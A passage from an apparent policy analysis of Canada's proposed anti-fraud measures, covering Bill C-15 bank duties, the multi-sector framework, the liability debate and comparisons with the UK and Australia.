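None of these duties is in force yet. The cabinet has to set the starting date, and the government wants the duties and the detailed regulations to take effect together. Mondaq's *Proposed Regulations Addressing Consumer-Targeted Fraud In Banking Released For Comment* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the scheduled date. The government had intended to make the regulations by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

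#### What the draft regulations would change

Many accounts come with wire and international transfers already turned on, in some cases for amounts up to $50,000. The draft regulations would make banks ask for separate consent to e-transfers, wire transfers and global money transfers. Someone who never sends wires could leave that feature off, and a thief who got into the account would have to turn it on first. Banks would not need to ask existing customers about features that are already turned on.

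The rules would give less protection when a scammer instructs the real account holder. In one version of the bank investigator fraud, the scammer tells the victim to raise her e-transfer limit to $10,000. Under the draft, a bank that has verified the customer's identity must raise the limit without delay. The next-business-day wait applies only when the bank has not verified it. Because the victim is the customer, she would pass the identity check, and the higher limit would take effect while the scammer was still on the phone. The bank could still hold the transfer if it met the bank's own criteria for a suspicious transfer.

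The Department of Finance expects the regulations to bring $2.9 billion in benefits over ten years, at a cost of $611 million. It counts only unauthorised fraud, which made up 38% of the fraud Canadians experienced in a six-month period of 2024. For 2027 it estimates the benefit like this:

| Type of transfer | Estimated fraud losses | Share of people who turn it off | Share of fraud that is unauthorised | Losses prevented in a full year |
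|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-transfer | $651 million | 10% | 38% | about $25 million |
| Wire | $2.7 billion | 25% | 38% | about $257 million |

The total is about $281 million for a full year. The department's figure for 2027 is $142 million, which fits a start in July.

The estimate is probably too high for the first few years. It assumes that a quarter of all customers will have wire transfers turned off from the start, although existing customers keep them unless they act. It also assumes that actual losses are about 13 times those reported to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which is probably too high because victims are more likely to report large losses. The second problem alone would not undermine the case for the rules, because benefits would still slightly exceed costs if actual losses were only three times the reported amount. But the two problems together could push the benefits below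 the costs.

#### Better figures, but perhaps not public ones

The annual reports could fill some of the gaps in Canada's fraud statistics. For each case, banks would record the type of fraud, the tactic, how the offender contacted the victim, the amount lost and the amount refunded. They would also record whether the customer had authorised the payment and the first three characters of the victim's postal code. Analysts could use these records to count impersonation losses in Toronto without relying on victims to call the police.

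The proposed list has no separate field for AI. The agency's summary for the finance minister would be confidential, and if 2028 is the first full year of data, the minister would receive it by the end of September 2029.

### The proposed Multi-Sector Anti-Fraud Framework

Bill C-15 applies only to banks, but a scam may begin with a call, text or advertisement that a bank never sees. In March 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) opened consultations on a National Anti-Fraud Strategy, led by the Department of Finance with 11 other departments and agencies. Its main proposal is a Multi-Sector Anti-Fraud Framework covering banks, phone companies and digital platforms, including social networks, messaging services and search engines. Platforms currently have no legislated duties for this kind of fraud and, according to the discussion paper, may earn money from advertisements that fraudsters buy.

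The Government of Canada proposes four kinds of duty. The examples below are possible rules rather than settled ones.

| Duty | Banks | Phone companies | Digital platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Warn customers before large transfers | Block or flag known fraudulent numbers | Sell advertising only to verified users |
| Detection | Monitor accounts in real time for unusual behaviour | Look for suspicious patterns in calls and texts | Look for fraudulent accounts and advertisements |
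| Disruption | Close accounts that fraudsters control | Cut off customers who commit fraud | Remove fraudulent accounts and content |
| Response | Handle reports and complaints, and repay losses linked to a breach | The same | The same |

Real-time monitoring could be especially useful against scammers who pose as bank investigators. If an elderly customer raises a limit, adds a new recipient and sends a large transfer within an hour, for the first time in years, the bank has good reason to call before releasing the money, even though each step alone may be legitimate.

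#### When a firm would have to repay

Under the framework, a firm that failed to meet its duties could have to repay a customer for losses caused by that failure. If several firms were at fault, they would divide the repayment. Suppose a victim loses $17,600, the average for Toronto's impersonation scams, after her phone company failed to block a number it knew was fraudulent and her bank ignored its own alert. If the phone company bore 40% of the fault, it would pay $7,040 and the bank would pay $10,560. If both companies had met their duties, she would get nothing, however convincing the caller was.

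It could be hard to prove that the breach caused the loss. For example, a bank might fail to notify a customer that her account had a new recipient. If she had added the recipient herself on the scammer's instructions, the bank could argue that a notification would have made no difference. She might reply that a well-worded warning would have alerted her to the scam, but neither side could show what she would have done.

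The discussion paper also proposes a simpler complaints process. A victim could file one complaint about several companies, and each would have to explain in writing how it had complied with its duties. A single outside body would review unresolved cases. Victims now have to take bank disputes to OBSI and phone bill disputes to the CCTS. The government has asked whether the new body's decisions should be binding, which could matter as much to victims as the duties.

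### Where the measures stand after the November budget

The budget took up the framework. It also said the government will consult on limiting customers' liability to $0 for unauthorised transactions from any type of account, unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to Blakes' *2026 Federal Budget* (2026). The limit would protect people whose accounts thieves have broken into, but not people who send the transfer themselves. Legal 500's *2026 Federal Budget* (2026) makes this clearer by describing the limit as covering unauthorised access to an account.

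The $0 limit and the framework would therefore protect different people. The limit would cover only unauthorised payments, but customers would not have to prove that the bank did anything wrong. The framework could also cover payments that customers were tricked into authorising, but only if a company had breached a duty. Disputes under the $0 limit would probably be mainly about whether the customer was grossly negligent, because many victims of fake investigators have given away a code or a PIN.

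| Measure | Position after the budget |
|---|---|
| Bank duties in Bill C-15 | Law passed, with a planned start on 1 July 2027 |
| $0 liability for unauthorised transactions | Government will consult |
| Multi-Sector Anti-Fraud Framework | Government will consult on draft legislation in 2027 |
| CRTC power to require fraud prevention | Announced in the budget |
| Financial Crimes Agency (Bill C-29) | Proposed, with a start expected in fall 2027 |
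| Crypto-ATM offence (Bill S-8) | Government tabled the bill on 3 November 2026 |

Gowling WLG's *Competition, Innovation, And Sovereignty* (2026) is the source for the date of consultation on the framework's draft legislation. BLG's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government was still consulting on the framework's structure and scope in late November. Companies will probably need time to prepare after Parliament passes a law, so victims are unlikely to benefit from the framework before 2028.

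*Budget 2026* (Collins, 2026), published on the day of the budget, reported a plan to let the CRTC require fraud prevention measures, the most direct change for phone companies. The CRTC already makes carriers authenticate and filter certain calls, but its powers come mainly from rules on telemarketing and unwanted communications. A specific power over fraud could let it set standards for how well carriers protect their customers.

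#### The Financial Crimes Agency

The government introduced legislation for the Financial Crimes Agency on 27 April 2026. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne highlights Spring Economic Update measures to fight financial crimes* (2026) describes the agency as the first federal law enforcement agency dedicated to sophisticated financial crimes. It would investigate fraud and money laundering and recover the proceeds. BLG and Gowling WLG expect it to start in fall 2027, while Legal 500 gives spring 2027.

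The agency is unlikely to take on a single $17,600 loss in Toronto, but it could investigate a group behind hundreds of such cases, including those in other provinces. This would address a weakness, as the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre collects reports but does not investigate them. Recovering money is harder because the offenders may have spent it or sent it abroad by the time investigators have linked the cases.

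### Crypto machines and instant payments

Bill S-8 would make it an offence to operate a cryptocurrency machine without a provincial licence. Coffey has described scammers directing older people to such machines, so the offence could affect the Toronto cases. Police could then act against an unlicensed operator without proving that the operator knew about a fraud. But the bill would not ban the machines, and a victim can lose money just as easily through a licensed one. How much it helps victims would depend on the conditions provinces set for a licence, such as low limits for new users or a delay before the cryptocurrency is transferred.

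The bill would also stop most businesses from accepting more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction, though banks and other deposit-taking institutions would be exempt. Scammers could get around this limit by telling victims to make several smaller payments. The Alberta customer's withdrawals show that people can follow such instructions for a long time.

Canada is also introducing the Real-Time Rail, a system for sending money between accounts instantly. Payments Canada, which operates the country's core payment systems, is responsible for it. The budget gave 9 November 2026 as the launch date. A Gowling WLG article from 25 November still called the launch "imminent", so it is unclear whether the system opened on time.

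Recipients can use money sent through the system immediately. This is useful for wages and bills, but it also lets a scammer move the money on while the victim is still on the phone. Banks would have to stop most fraudulent payments before sending them, because the account may be empty if they try to recall the money an hour later. E-transfers already often arrive within minutes, so the change may matter most for larger payments that now take longer.

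Interac, which runs e-transfers, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) that the new instant payment system would launch with fraud protections built in. It hoped to avoid the increase in scams that other countries had seen after introducing instant payments. Interac supplies those protections, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and the protections have not yet been tested against Canadian scammers on a large scale.

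### The Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange

Banks and phone companies have started sharing information without waiting for the framework. On 14 October 2026, EnStream (2026) announced the Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange, a platform for members to share confirmed fraud intelligence. EnStream is a joint venture of Bell, Rogers and Telus, according to a company profile on Business Wire. Telecompaper's *Canadian telcos, financial firms launch shared fraud intelligence exchange* lists all three as members, along with Scotiabank, RBC, National Bank, Desjardins, CIBC and BMO. The exchange grew out of a pilot between Rogers and CIBC.

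Sharing information between banks and phone companies could help when scammers reuse resources such as phone numbers. If one bank confirms that a callback number belongs to a fraudster, the phone companies could disconnect it, and other banks could look for customers who have called it. Sharing the number shown on caller ID would not help when a scammer has forged it to match the bank's own.

Information about confirmed frauds also tends to arrive after somebody has lost money, so it does little for the first victim. A scammer who changes numbers and accounts every day may stay ahead of the exchange. Telecompaper's list of members, which may not be complete, includes no social media companies and doesn't include TD, the bank that Kimberly Liew's caller claimed to represent. Membership also doesn't guarantee that a bank will act on a warning, or repay a customer if it fails to act.

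A British service called Scam Signal uses phone data earlier, while a payment is in progress. A bank can match suspicious phone activity to a risky transfer, then pause the payment or contact the customer. This seems well suited to stopping scammers who pose as bank investigators, because they often keep victims on the phone while they pay. The GSMA, the mobile industry association that launched the service, says it reduced the number of UK scam victims by up to 41% and fraud losses by up to 44%, according to ITWeb's *GSMA brings real-time scam detection to SA banks* (2026). The GSMA is promoting its own product and reporting its best results, so a typical bank might see a smaller effect.

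### Should banks repay deceived customers?

Duff Conacher of Democracy Watch, a Canadian advocacy group, wants banks to refund fraud victims unless the banks can prove they took proper care to protect them. Martins' case shows the practical advantage of this rule, since a bank has the call records, login history and fraud alerts, while the customer may have only her memory of what happened. Conacher told CityNews that the Liberals and the Conservatives had both voted against amendments to strengthen Bill C-15. A finance department official replied that the bill was a first step and that more measures would follow within a year.

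In *CBA responses to the National Anti‑Fraud Strategy consultation*, the Canadian Bankers Association accepts that firms may have to repay customers in some cases, but it wants a narrower rule. It asks for a test of commercial reasonableness, meaning whether the firm maintained appropriate controls, and wants any negligence by the customer to be considered. It argues that automatic refunds could make customers less vigilant.

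This argument has some force for a customer who ignores a clear warning because she expects a refund. It is weaker for bank investigator fraud, where the victim believes she is protecting her savings and doesn't know she is taking a risk. A refund also wouldn't spare her the fear, lost time or worry about stolen personal details, so she would still have reason to be careful.

Liability also affects how carefully a bank watches for scams. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's software estimates a 2% chance that a $10,000 transfer is a scam, for an expected loss of $200. Calling the customer costs the bank $15 and would stop half of such scams, which saves $100 on average. If the bank bears the loss, calling saves it an average of $85 after the cost of the call, but if the customer bears the loss, the bank spends $15 to save the customer money. Banks already make some of these calls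 to keep their customers' trust, but liability would give them a reason to make more.

The association's other main argument is that fraud usually starts outside the banking system, with a call, text or advertisement. That is a reason to share the cost with phone companies and platforms, as the framework proposes, but it isn't a reason for the victim to pay when none of them does. The banks have a stronger case for legal protection when they delay a payment in good faith, because a bank that faces complaints for every mistaken delay will be slower to intervene. Legitimate customers would also need a quick way to release their money.

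Bank industry groups had earlier asked the government to rely on voluntary measures, including the work of the Canadian Anti-Scam Coalition, a group of banks, phone companies and technology firms. The Department of Finance rejected this approach because protection would differ from bank to bank and the regulator could not enforce the measures. In 2024 the department also asked whether banks should accept liability for more kinds of unauthorised transactions. Bill C-15 did not include that change, and two years later the government is preparing to consult on it again.

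The Consumers Council warns that the budget's fraud promises depend on laws the government has yet to write. Consumer groups may have less influence over the draft law because, unlike the banks, they may struggle to fund their submissions. Thirteen consumer associations have criticised the government for not restoring a $5 million funding programme, and the council expects its own funding for this work to end on 31 March 2027.

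#### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK has gone furthest towards automatic repayment. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that scammers use. Victims don't have to show that either firm broke a rule, although a firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. Even under the framework, a Toronto victim with the same loss would have no comparable right unless she could connect the loss to a company's breach.

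The Canadian Bankers Association cites British results in support of public awareness campaigns. In the first half of 2025, UK banks stopped £870 million in unauthorised fraud, 20% more than a year earlier, and losses from remote banking fraud fell by nearly a quarter. These results came while mandatory reimbursement was in force, although the association warns that refunds weaken vigilance. The figures can't show whether the reimbursement rule made people careless or reduced scams, because they mainly concern unauthorised fraud, which the rule doesn't cover.

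Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is closer to the Canadian proposal. It is designed to place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, and to have the country's competition and consumer regulator coordinate enforcement. Ostler, the association's head, told The Logic that Australian fraud losses had fallen by 39%. He apparently said this in 2025, the year Australia passed the law, before companies had to follow detailed rules under it. The fall is therefore better evidence for the earlier voluntary cooperation and public campaigns than for legal duties or repayment.
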